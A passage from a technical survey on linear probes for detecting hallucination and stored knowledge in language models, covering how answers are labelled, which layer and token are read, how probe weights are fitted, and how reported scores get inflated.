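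*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) tries to remove the distracting features before the search begins. The original method subtracts one mean from the activations for all "Yes" prompts and another from those for all "No" prompts, which leaves the "Banana" effect in place. Cluster-norm first groups similar activations and then normalises within each group, which removes features that distinguish the groups. This should work against a prominent distractor that splits the data into clusters, but it helps less with Alice's general attitude, which is the same in every prompt.

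*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) applied CCS to harmful statements and their safe counterparts in 16 models. It also added a check to the method, replacing the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt" to see whether the probe's scores got worse, as they should if the probe depends on the negation's meaning. The scores got worse in only some of the models.

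None of these repairs solves the problem shown by the theorems. A probe for "Banana" or for what Alice thinks can still be perfectly consistent, both relatively and absolutely. The better versions of CCS find the main contrast in a set of pairs more reliably, but whether that contrast is knowledge depends on the pairs. To check, researchers have to compare the probe's output with answers they already trust, so they again need the labels that CCS was meant to replace.

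## Labelling answers as recalled, guessed or confabulated

Reliable labels are hard to get because researchers cannot directly observe whether a model recalled an answer or made it up. They can observe only what the model outputs, how the output changes when they ask again, and whether it matches an answer key. Every label is therefore a proxy for how the model produced the answer, and a probe trained on these labels will learn to predict that proxy.

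### One graded answer

The simplest scheme is to ask each question once and compare the answer with a reference. Correct answers are labelled as recalled and incorrect ones as confabulated, so a guess that happens to be right is mislabelled as recalled.

Suppose a model answers questions with four options. It recalls the answer to 40% of them and picks at random on the other 60%, so a quarter of its guesses are right:

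$$0.40 + 0.60\times 0.25 = 0.55, \qquad \frac{0.15}{0.55}\approx 0.27$$

The model gets 55% of the questions right, and 27% of its right answers are lucky guesses. A perfect recall detector would agree with the correctness labels on the recalled answers (40% of all answers) and the wrong guesses (45%) but disagree on the lucky guesses (15%). Its accuracy would be 85% and its AUROC 0.86. No probe can do better except by chance, because a model that lacks the fact has no information about which of its random guesses are right.

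Lucky guesses harm testing more than training. The activations for guesses get both labels, in a ratio of one to three, so a classifier with enough data would still learn to separate them from recall. But someone who reads that a probe scored 85% can't tell whether the probe or the labels caused the missing 15%.

Lucky guesses are usually less common on open-ended questions, but not always. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues credit to Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite (non-prime) integer between 1 and 100 will be right about 75% of the time if it picks integers at random.

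### Errors by the grader

Labelling also requires a way to decide whether an answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues used string comparison, and included ten example questions in each prompt so that the answers would be in a suitable format. Many studies use ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference, and count answers that score below some cutoff as hallucinations. Others use a second language model to grade the answers.

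To check a grader, researchers have people label a sample of the same answers and often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement, and $p_e$ is the rate expected if both graders assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. If two graders each call half of the answers wrong, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.8.

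*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two automatic graders, ROUGE-L and an AI judge (GPT-4o mini), with human graders on 200 answers from Mistral-7B. Three people graded every answer, with a kappa of 0.799 among them. The agreement score with the human consensus was 0.723 for the judge and 0.142 for ROUGE-L. The human graders confirmed 74% of the errors flagged by the judge, but only 40% of those flagged by ROUGE-L. The sample probably makes ROUGE-L look worse than it is on ordinary answers, because the researchers picked it to represent cases where ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed.

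Random grading errors only lower a probe's score, as lucky guesses do. Systematic errors are worse because a probe can learn them. ROUGE-L tends to give low scores to long answers because their extra words match nothing in a short reference, so a detector that responds to length will appear to detect hallucination. *The Illusion of Progress* shows how much scores can depend on the grader. On one set of Mistral's answers, perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer's words were, had an AUROC of 0.852 against ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 against the judge's labels. Eigenscore, which measures how consistent the activations are across several answers, fell from 0.873 to 0.669.

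AI judges also make a systematic error. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two standards for labelling an answer a hallucination. Under reference faithfulness, an answer is a hallucination if the reference does not support every claim in it. Under factual correctness, it is a hallucination only if a claim contradicts the reference or is false. If the reference is just "Willy Brandt", the answer "Willy Brandt, who was born in Lübeck" is a hallucination under the first standard but not under the second.

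Valjakka and colleagues collected answers from three models to the same 300 questions, and one person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two people's labels agreed with a kappa of 0.808. Seven AI judges and several simpler graders all agreed with the human labels substantially less than the two people agreed with each other. For most combinations of judge and answering model, replacing a prompt about faithfulness with one about factual correctness improved agreement with the human labels and reduced the share of errors that were false alarms. A probe trained on faithfulness labels could partly learn to detect answers that add detail.

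A grader must also decide how to count "I don't know". *The Illusion of Progress* used a judge to sort answers into correct, incorrect and refused, but then counted refusals as hallucinations. Doing so can inflate a detector's score. In Kazei's experiment, 147 of Qwen3-1.7B's 549 failures were refusals. If these count as hallucinations, a detector that recognises only refusals catches 27% of the hallucinations with no false alarms and has an AUROC of 0.63, without detecting any confabulations.

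### The share of correct answers over many samples

Asking the same question several times removes most lucky guesses. In the four-option example, suppose the model answers each question five times and picks afresh whenever it guesses. If only questions with five correct answers count as recalled, a guess passes with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

Guesses make up 60% of the questions, so about 0.06% of all questions get the wrong label, and a perfect recall detector scores 99.94%. A majority rule mislabels 6.2% of all questions, because three or more of five guesses are right 10.4% of the time.

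The strict rule, which requires all five answers to be correct, misses some stored facts if recall is not perfectly reliable. A model that outputs each stored fact correctly on 95% of attempts gets all five answers right for only 77% of its stored facts.

Repetition also fails when the guesses are not independent. Suppose the model can't recall the answer but favours one option and picks it on all five attempts. If that option is no more likely to be right than the others, the model will be right all five times on a quarter of such questions. Those answers will be labelled "recalled", and the perfect detector again scores 85%. Shuffling the options before each attempt helps if the model favours a position, such as C, but not if it favours an option for its content, such as the most famous name.

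Kadavath and colleagues trained P(IK) to predict the share of sampled answers that were correct. They sampled 30 answers to each question and repeated the question in the training data once per answer. If 20 answers were right, the question appeared 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know", so the best prediction was two thirds. Zhou and colleagues sampled 15 answers to each question and had GPT-4.1 mini grade them. They labelled a question mostly correct if the share of correct answers was above 0.6 and mostly wrong if it was below 0.4. They left out the questions in between, which removes many ambiguous questions but not all. A question that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly still has a 30% chance of being put in one of the two classes.

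The share of correct answers depends on the whole prompt as well as on what the model has stored. When Zhou and colleagues added a misleading passage, the shares clustered near zero, even for some questions the model had usually answered correctly without it. Going by the label alone, the model would seem to have stored nothing about those questions.

### Agreement in meaning

Semantic entropy, the measure that Farquhar and colleagues use to detect confabulation, needs no answer key. It measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies. The method samples several answers, typically ten, and groups them by meaning, with a second language model deciding whether two answers entail each other. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls into group $c$, the simplest version of semantic entropy is

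$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Ten answers with the same meaning give 0. Seven with one meaning and three with another give 0.61, and ten different meanings give 2.30.

Across 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy detected incorrect answers with an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed over exact wordings reached 0.691, and a linear probe trained on correctness reached 0.687. The 0.790 may understate how well semantic entropy detects what Farquhar and colleagues mean by confabulation. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is 0 and the answer counts as a miss, but by their definition it is not a confabulation.

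Grouping answers by meaning can also go wrong. LLaMA 2 Chat 70B sometimes dated the launch of BSkyB's digital service to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998. The method treated these as two different meanings and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) turned these scores into labels for a linear probe. They computed the entropy of ten sampled answers to each question and split the scores into high and low at the cutoff that made each group as uniform as possible. They then trained logistic regression to predict the group from a single activation, taken either at the last token of the question or near the end of one separately generated answer. The trained probe needs no sampling. It predicted the label with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95 near the end of the answer, depending on the model and question set, and did slightly worse at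 the last token of the question.

Kossen and colleagues also tested whether the entropy probes could predict wrong answers, and compared them with probes trained directly on correctness. On question sets like those in training, both did about equally well. On question sets left out of training, the entropy probes had AUROCs 0.02 to 0.11 higher, depending on the model, but did worse than full semantic entropy. The paper offers two explanations for the entropy probes' advantage, and its experiments don't show which is right. Uncertainty may be easier to find in activations because it is a property of the model, whereas correctness also depends on the world. Or the correctness probes may have learned which topics were hard in their training data.

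To test whether the probe relied on shortcuts, researchers gave Llama-2-7B a passage that contained the answer to each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, even though its training data had no such passages.

Labels based on entropy depend partly on the type of question. If every answer is either yes or no, the entropy cannot exceed $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, even if the model guesses at random. Kossen and colleagues saw very high AUROCs for Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, even in early layers. They attributed this to the many yes-or-no questions, which a probe could recognise without detecting any uncertainty. Lucky guesses are also most common on these questions, so a low-entropy label is weak evidence that the model recalled the answer.

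### Stability under rewording

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, tested whether rewording a question could get a model from a wrong answer to the right one. They asked each question in its original wording and then in 30 paraphrases, combined with several instructions and five sampling settings. They sorted the questions that the model got wrong in the original wording into three classes:

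- **Semantic illusion.** At least one variant gets the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty.** No variant gets the right answer, but the model expresses doubt at least once.
- **Confabulation.** Every answer is wrong, and the model never expresses doubt.

Kim and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. About ten paraphrases were enough for the labels to agree with those from all 30 at a kappa of about 0.8. They also checked whether the paraphrases hinted at the correct answer, and found that on average the paraphrases made it no more probable than the original wording did.

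The mix of errors depends heavily on the prompt's instructions. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. After one added instruction invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4%, semantic illusions were 64% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. So for most of the questions first labelled as confabulation, the model would express doubt if the prompt invited it to.

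Lucky guesses can also affect this label, because one correct answer is enough to class a question as a semantic illusion. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, ten independent attempts will include a right answer 40% of the time, and thirty will 79% of the time. In the typical semantic illusion, Gemma was right on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%. That could mean the model has the fact but rarely retrieves it, or that it is guessing. Kim and colleagues call their confabulation rate an upper bound on inaccessible knowledge, because more paraphrases can only move questions out of the confabulation class. But lucky guesses also move out questions whose answers the model lacks, so the rate could also be too low.

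The table compares their classes with the other schemes. It assumes that the model makes ten attempts without expressing doubt, and that rewording a question has the same effect as resampling the answer.

| Answers over ten attempts | Share correct | Semantic entropy | Confabulation for Farquhar and colleagues? | Class for Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer each time | 1.0 | 0 | No | Not an error |
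| Wrong at first, right three times later | 0.3 | 0.61 or more | Yes, when wrong | Semantic illusion |
| The same wrong answer each time | 0 | 0 | No | Confabulation |
| A different wrong answer each time | 0 | 2.30 | Yes | Confabulation |

The two definitions of confabulation agree on only one kind of error, a wrong answer that changes every time.

Existing methods behave differently across Kim and colleagues' classes. Seven methods that rely on uncertainty corrected 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. They also gave their highest average score to expressed uncertainty (0.61, against 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions), so a benchmark that counts hedged answers as hallucinations inflates their results. When the instructions allowed "I don't know", the methods missed half of the remaining confabulations. Of the uncertainty-based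 methods, those that use internal signals were best at detecting confabulations, which is encouraging for probes.

### Ignorance, and error despite knowledge

A model may answer wrongly even when it has the relevant fact. *Learning to Trust Your Feelings* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2024) separates whether a model has the fact from whether its reply reflects that honestly, which gives four states. The model can have the fact and state it, have the fact but get it wrong, lack the fact and reply that it lacks it, or lack the fact and make something up.

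One study sampled five answers per question and scored them for consistency. Scores above the 65th percentile counted as correct and scores below the 35th as incorrect. A question was labelled "known" if all five answers counted as correct and "unknown" if all five counted as incorrect. Linear probes at the last token of the question predicted this label with a peak accuracy above 85% in most of the models and settings tested.

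These labels are relative because they are based on percentiles, so about a third of a model's answers would count as incorrect even if it had learned every answer. The all-or-nothing rule also leaves out mixed cases, where errors despite knowledge are most likely to appear. Liang and colleagues later built an automatic labelling tool that has a "mixed" class, and its labels matched a person's on 81% of 200 examples. But the tool's score includes the output of their own probe, so using it to evaluate that probe would be partly circular. Other researchers label answers by intervening on the model, for example by blocking attention to the subject of the question.

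In *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025) labelled facts by how highly the model ranks the correct answer, rather than by the answer it generates. They built prompts such as "The director of the movie Inception is" from a database of footballers, films, cities and songs. A fact counts as known if more of the correct answer's tokens rank among the model's 500 most likely than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if more rank in the bottom 30%. This method avoids errors from matching the generated text to the correct answer. It also labels single facts instead of whole entities, which matters because 1,865 of the 3,669 entities were neither fully known nor fully forgotten in Gemma 2 2B.

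The Gemma model had 7,380 known and 7,268 forgotten examples. A linear probe at the last prompt token reached a test accuracy of 0.820, against a baseline of 0.509, and an AUROC of 0.896. Results for the Pythia models were weaker. The probe for the largest, with 12 billion parameters, reached an accuracy of 0.794 against a baseline of 0.674. The probe for the smallest reached 0.822, no better than its baseline, which was high because the classes were so unequal. Putting other statements about the same entity before the prompt lowered the Gemma probe's accuracy to 0.650.

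These labels are very lenient. A token ranked 400th counts as known even though the model would almost never output it, so the model would get many "known" facts wrong. The rank probably also depends on the type of answer. When a prompt asks for a year, digits are likely to rank high whether or not the model has learned the date, so a probe could gain accuracy just by detecting that kind of question. Tamoyan and colleagues did remove some problematic templates and relations, including city coordinates.

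### True, false or neither

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, label statements instead of answers, and they object to having only two labels. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never encountered Bissau in training has no support for either the statement or its negation. They write $K$ for what the model has stored and define three cases for a statement $\phi$, with thresholds $\zeta$ and $\xi$:

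- true if $P(\phi \mid K) \ge \zeta$
- false if $P(\neg\phi \mid K) \ge \xi$
- neither if both probabilities fall below their thresholds

Nobody can compute these probabilities directly, so the researchers built the third class from invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Their three datasets cover cities, drugs and word meanings, and each includes negated statements. The cities dataset has 2,768 true statements, 2,732 false ones and 1,752 that are neither.

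The sAwMIL method (sparse-aware multiple-instance learning) treats a statement as a bag of token activations, only a few of which may carry the signal. It trains a linear classifier on whole bags, uses it to select the most informative tokens, and trains a second classifier on the resulting token labels. It repeats this for each class against the other two and combines the three scores into probabilities. Conformal prediction then outputs a set of labels calibrated to contain the right one with a chosen frequency, so an uncertain case can get two labels.

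Across 16 open models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, three-class probes did substantially better than two-class ones. The two-class probes could return "neither" when confidence was low, but they often classified statements about invented things as true or false with high confidence. The directions for true and false were not opposites, since their effective rank was 1.93 for sAwMIL and would be close to 1 if they lay on a single axis.

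The objection about Bissau applies to these datasets too, because the true and false labels come from reference databases. "PR-104 is indicated for the treatment of tumors" is labelled "true" even if a small model has never learned about that drug. The "neither" statements all use invented names, so a probe for this third class may only be detecting unfamiliar names, the same confound as in Ardoin and colleagues' questions about invented entities. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their third class needs checking against more natural examples.

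### Labels made by altering the model

All of these schemes need questions that the model sometimes gets wrong, and such questions become harder to find as models improve. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) damage the model so that it fails on easy questions. They do this either with dropout, which randomly sets some of the numbers in the attention layers to zero, or with unlearning, which trains the model to increase its error on chosen questions. They label the damaged model's answers right or wrong, train a linear probe on its activations, and run the probe on the original model.

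The training data were 1,000 easy multiple-choice questions, on which each of the three original models was over 90% accurate. The tests used two much harder sets, GPQA and the science questions of MMLU-Pro. Three models, two test sets and two token positions (before and after the answer) gave 12 settings. The main measure was the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability of a correct answer and the outcome, 1 or 0 (lower is better). Dropout improved the Brier score over that of probes trained on the undamaged model in 11 settings, and unlearning did so in 10. But dropout improved the AUROC in only 6 settings and unlearning in 4.

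Llama-3.1-8B's results on GPQA show why the Brier score and AUROC differ. The model answered only 24.7% of the questions correctly, but the probe trained on its undamaged activations had been trained almost entirely on correct answers, so it predicted success far too often. Dropout cut the probe's Brier score before the answer from 0.719 to 0.267, while its AUROC changed little, from 0.550 to 0.592.

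A probe that always outputs 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, and the dropout probes beat that in only 4 of the 12 settings. Most of the improvement therefore comes from making an overconfident probe less confident. Hager and colleagues recognise this when they compare their method to recalibration. The labels correctly record when the damaged model fails, but the AUROCs are little evidence that these failures resemble the original model's uncertainty.

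## Choosing the layer, the token and the classifier

Each labelled answer has an activation for every token at every layer, and most linear probes use only one. A researcher has to choose the token and the layer, and also how to fit the probe's weights. These choices affect what the probe can detect, and some can raise its reported score without improving the probe.

### Which token to read

The last prompt token comes before any of the answer, so its activation can reflect how familiar the question is but not which answer the model goes on to sample. If the model answers a question correctly on some attempts and wrongly on others, the probe gives the same score each time. This limits its AUROC. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on half of the questions and 20% of the time on the rest, and a probe tells the two groups apart perfectly. A random right answer comes from the easier group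 with probability 0.8, and a random wrong answer with probability 0.2. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is

$$0.8\times 0.8+\tfrac12\left(0.8\times 0.2+0.2\times 0.8\right)=0.80$$

The limit disappears if the model always picks the most probable token, because the prompt then determines the answer.

A probe applied before the model answers can give an early warning, and the wording of the answer can't affect its score. Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, trained such probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted correct answers on other factual datasets, and did better than the models' stated confidence. But the early signal can be weak. In *Detection Without Correction* (2026), the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.630 before the first output token and 0.601 four tokens later. Measures of output confidence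 were more accurate, but they require the model to start answering.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, compared several token positions in freely written answers and used validation data to choose the layer for each position. The table gives AUROCs for predicting whether the answer was right.

| Token | What its activation can reflect | Mistral-7B, trivia | Mistral-7B, maths | Llama-3-8B, trivia |
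|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last prompt token | The question | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Last token of the exact answer | The question and the answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Last generated token | The question and the whole reply | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.81 |

The exact answer is the part of the reply that determines whether it is correct, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Finding it takes a second language model, which adds computation. Probes on the last generated token do worse in all three columns, even though that token comes after the rest of the reply and can carry information from all of it. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, attribute this to the ends of replies, which often repeat earlier text or drift off the subject. They got better results from the last token of the first sentence, which is easy to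 find.

The model predicts "Hartford" from the activation on the preceding token. The activation on "Hartford" itself is computed only after the word has become part of the input. A probe at that position may therefore detect how plausible the answer looks once written, which is useful for catching errors but is weaker evidence of how the model arrived at the answer.

For multiple-choice questions, probing after the model answers may work only slightly better than probing before. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) compared the two in models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. Probes that used the answer had AUROCs that were on average 0.005 higher in the instruction-tuned models and 0.030 higher in the base models.

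Another option is to average the activations over all the answer's tokens. On financial questions, *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that this worked better than using the last prompt token in all three model families tested. But the averages already gave AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.70 before the first layer, where they are averages of the vectors looked up for each token, so part of the signal must come from the words in the answer.

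### Which layer to read

A layer sweep trains a separate probe at each layer. Accuracy usually rises through the early layers and peaks or levels off between the middle and the end. The usual explanation is that early layers have not yet combined enough information, while the last ones are specialised for predicting the next word.

*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) measured how much a poor choice of layer lowers AUROC, using three models of about 7 billion parameters and three benchmarks that supply both factual and hallucinated answers. Average AUROC was 0.910 a quarter of the way up the model, 0.941 in the middle and 0.918 at the last layer, compared with 0.952 when the best layer was used in each case. The best layer varies between models and tasks. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026), the median best layer for reading a finished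 answer was 68% of the way up a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 89% of the way up one with 32 billion.

It is tempting to run the sweep on the test set and report the best layer, but the maximum of many noisy scores is too high on average. Suppose a model has 30 layers with no information about the label, and the test set has 50 examples of each class. Chance gives each AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.058. If the layers' errors were independent, the best of the 30 would score about 0.62 on average:

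$$0.5 + 2.04\times 0.058 \approx 0.62$$

With 1,000 examples of each class, it would be 0.53. The actual inflation is smaller because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, and so most of their errors.

*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) found that choosing among twelve layers on test data inflated accuracy by 0.001 to 0.019. The inflation was larger in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studies models of brain recordings, where it averaged 0.034 and reached 0.191. In 9 of that paper's 36 cases, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the model's output only because the researchers had chosen the layer on test data.

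One way to avoid this is to choose the layer by cross-validation on the training data, which means training on part of the data, scoring the rest, and rotating the parts. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) does this while keeping both halves of each contrast pair in the same part. Another way is to fix the layer in advance. *Confidently Wrong* used the layer two thirds of the way up, which was the best layer for two models and had an AUROC only 0.013 below the best layer's for the third. Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions from the five layers that did best in cross-validation, which gave an AUROC of 0.954.

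Choosing a layer by validation accuracy can still lead to a poor choice if the validation data are too similar to the training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found that this method selected layers 4 and 5 for two probes on Llama-3.3-70B, and the probes did poorly at those layers on most evaluations. At such early layers, the probes had probably learned the wording that the training and validation prompts shared.

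### Fitting the weights

Logistic regression, the most common choice, looks for the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that minimise

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i\left(w\cdot h_i+b\right)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other. The sum penalises scores on the wrong side. If a recall example scores 2, as the Obama prompt did earlier, it adds 0.13 when its label is recall and 2.13 when its label is the opposite.

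The last term is the L2 penalty, which discourages large weights. Without it, if a direction separates the training examples perfectly, doubling the weights along that direction always lowers the loss, so the weights would grow without limit. The penalty also affects the direction of $w$. When the classes are the same size, a very strong penalty makes $w$ point along the difference of means. A weaker penalty lets the probe adjust that direction to cancel features that vary within the classes, but also lets it fit noise in the training data.

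Researchers usually rescale each coordinate to the same spread before fitting. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) explains that the penalty applies equally to all weights. A coordinate with large values needs only a small weight to influence the score, so without rescaling the penalty has little effect on it.

### Why a perfect fit means little

Kazei's refusal probe had 549 examples with 2,048 coordinates each. Suppose someone replaced the labels with coin flips. Fitting them exactly means solving

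$$w\cdot h_i+b=y_i \quad\text{for } i=1,\dots,549$$

This gives 549 equations in 2,049 unknowns, which have a solution for every possible set of labels unless the activations line up in some special way. A theorem Thomas Cover proved in 1965 implies that a linear classifier in 2,048 dimensions has an even chance of perfectly separating 4,098 randomly labelled points.

Perfect separation of the training data is common. *RAPTOR* (2026) found it in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer, so high training accuracy is not evidence of a signal. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), which had 100 examples and 8,192 coordinates, scored its probe only on held-out examples and chose the penalty in an inner round of cross-validation. It also repeated the whole procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to measure the accuracy expected by chance.

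A probe trained on shuffled labels should score at chance on new examples. *To See or To Please* (2026) ran this check on 1,000 examples from vision-language models, and balanced accuracy was no higher than 0.53 at any layer. The check can expose leaks between training and test data, but it can't show whether a probe trained on the real labels has learned the intended property or something correlated with it.

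Overfitting can also make a probe worse on new data. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes to detect answers that a supplied passage did not support. Even with 15,090 training examples, AUROC was 0.087 to 0.202 higher on the training data than on the test data. Reducing the activations to their first 512 principal components cut the gap to between 0.009 and 0.013. Training on the full activations with a well-chosen regularization penalty worked about as well. Lee and colleagues raised AUROC from 0.935 to 0.957 in instruction-tuned models just by making the penalty a thousand times stronger than the default in common software.

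Dimension reduction can also discard the signal, as it did for Ardoin and colleagues' medical questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.795 from the five components with the most variance and 0.926 from five chosen using the labels. This second method beat logistic regression on the full activations with 200 examples or fewer, but not with 500 or more.

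### A shift in the mean

Lee and colleagues also tested how much of the signal lies along the difference-of-means direction. They estimated this direction on training data and averaged the results over all nine combinations of model and benchmark.

| What the probe uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Full activation, with L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Full activation, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Difference of means and four further directions | 0.891 |
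| Difference of means only | 0.834 |
| Everything except the difference of means | 0.499 |

The result in the last row, which looks the most striking, follows almost automatically from the arithmetic. For any weights $w$, the gap between the two classes' average scores is $w\cdot(\mu^+-\mu^-)$. Removing the difference of means from the activations makes this gap zero for every $w$, which leaves a linear probe almost nothing to use.

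The removed direction may still be a poor probe on its own. In the earlier example with activations $(1+c,\,c)$ and $(-1+c,\,c)$, removing the difference of means leaves only $c$, which is unrelated to the class, but a probe needs $c$ to correct the scores along the removed direction.

The gap between 0.834 and 0.952 suggests that something similar happens in real activations. A method that estimates how coordinates vary together and corrects for it reached 0.920, closing about 73% of the gap. Comparing logistic regression with a small neural network (MLP) gives better evidence that the signal is a shift in the mean. The MLP can also use differences in the spread or shape of the classes' distributions, but its AUROC stayed within 0.002 of logistic regression's.

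Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found much the same with three models and four datasets. Linear probes had AUROCs of 0.904 to 1.000, and MLP probes were within 0.01 of them in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. But with at most 400 items per dataset, the MLP had only about 280 training examples, too few to rule out a more complicated pattern. The test sets had about 80 items, and Aiersilan apparently chose the best layer by the same test scores the paper reports, so the AUROCs are probably somewhat inflated.

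A more serious limitation of both studies is that the model read answers supplied by the benchmarks instead of writing its own. The probes may therefore be detecting how the model reacts to a false statement, or some habit of whoever wrote the false answers. When Lee and colleagues tested their direction on Qwen2.5-7B's own answers to TruthfulQA questions, the AUROC fell from 0.943 on supplied answers to 0.477, slightly below chance. The difference of means for the model's own answers was also almost perpendicular to the original direction. Mrykhin and Malykh trained and tested linear probes on models' own answers and got AUROCs between 0.514 and 0.821.

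### When a more complex probe helps

The evidence from individual tokens is less clear. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, report that an MLP beat a linear probe on three of four datasets, including by 0.953 to 0.902 on long factual answers. However, the paper's AUROC and accuracy columns are identical to four decimal places for every probe, so at least one is presumably wrong. In *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026), logistic regression was best on one model (average AUROC 0.762) and a method based on decision trees was best on the other (0.753).

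Changing the activations is a more reliable way to improve detection. Mrykhin and Malykh inserted a few trainable vectors into the model's input and trained them together with a linear probe. This raised AUROC by 0.027 to 0.113 in eight of nine tests, with no clear gain in the ninth. Because the added vectors change the model's computation, the result doesn't show what a linear probe could detect in the original activations.

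### Scoring every token of a long answer

A long answer can contain both correct and invented details, so a single score for the whole reply is of limited use. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model writes it. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, labelled entities such as names, dates and citations as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two counted as hallucinated, so an obscure but true detail can get the wrong label.

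A person checked 50 labels and agreed with 84% of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 80.6% of these errors, but it flagged 15.8% of the entities it marked in unaltered text.

Labelling whole phrases creates a problem for training. If a model gives the wrong year in "born in 2002", every token in the phrase is labelled as hallucinated, although only the final digits are wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore shift gradually during training from a loss on every token to a loss on the highest score in the phrase. Suppose four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. Their average loss is

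$$\frac{-3\ln 0.1-\ln 0.9}{4}\approx 1.75$$

whereas the loss on the highest score is $-\ln 0.9\approx 0.11$, so the probe no longer has to give "born" a high score. For a correct phrase, the same rule requires every token to score low.

The probes take their input from the layer 95% of the way through the model. Obeso and colleagues also trained versions with LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to the model's weights. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B.

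| Test set | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.645 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.812 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.780 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The linear probe's advantage is clearest on long answers. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the probe did slightly worse than next-token entropy on TriviaQA (0.918 against 0.938) and slightly worse than semantic entropy on MATH. The TriviaQA scores are inflated because the test kept only questions that the model answered correctly on all five attempts or on none.

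The linear probe for the 70B model catches 65% of the hallucinated entities in LongFact, and the LoRA version catches 72%, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of the supported entities. These figures count only marked entities, so false alarms elsewhere in the text don't affect them. The labels also don't fit some errors well, such as a false claim that one real person worked with another, because neither name is invented.

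LoRA probes also worked on text written by other models, usually with a loss of only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUROC. Rathmayr and colleagues' probes used only the activations of a model that did not write the answer, and they detected unsupported answers with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894. In that task, the supplied passage contains the evidence, so the reading model can compare the answer with it. In Obeso and colleagues' task, the reading model has only its stored knowledge and the style of the text to go on. A probe can therefore score highly at an answer token without detecting any trace of the writing model's own uncertainty.

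## Testing whether the probe reads the question text or the format

The activation at the last prompt token encodes the question's topic, its length and any date it mentions, and may also encode whether the model knows the answer. If topic, length or date predicts the model's failures, a probe can score well by detecting only that feature.

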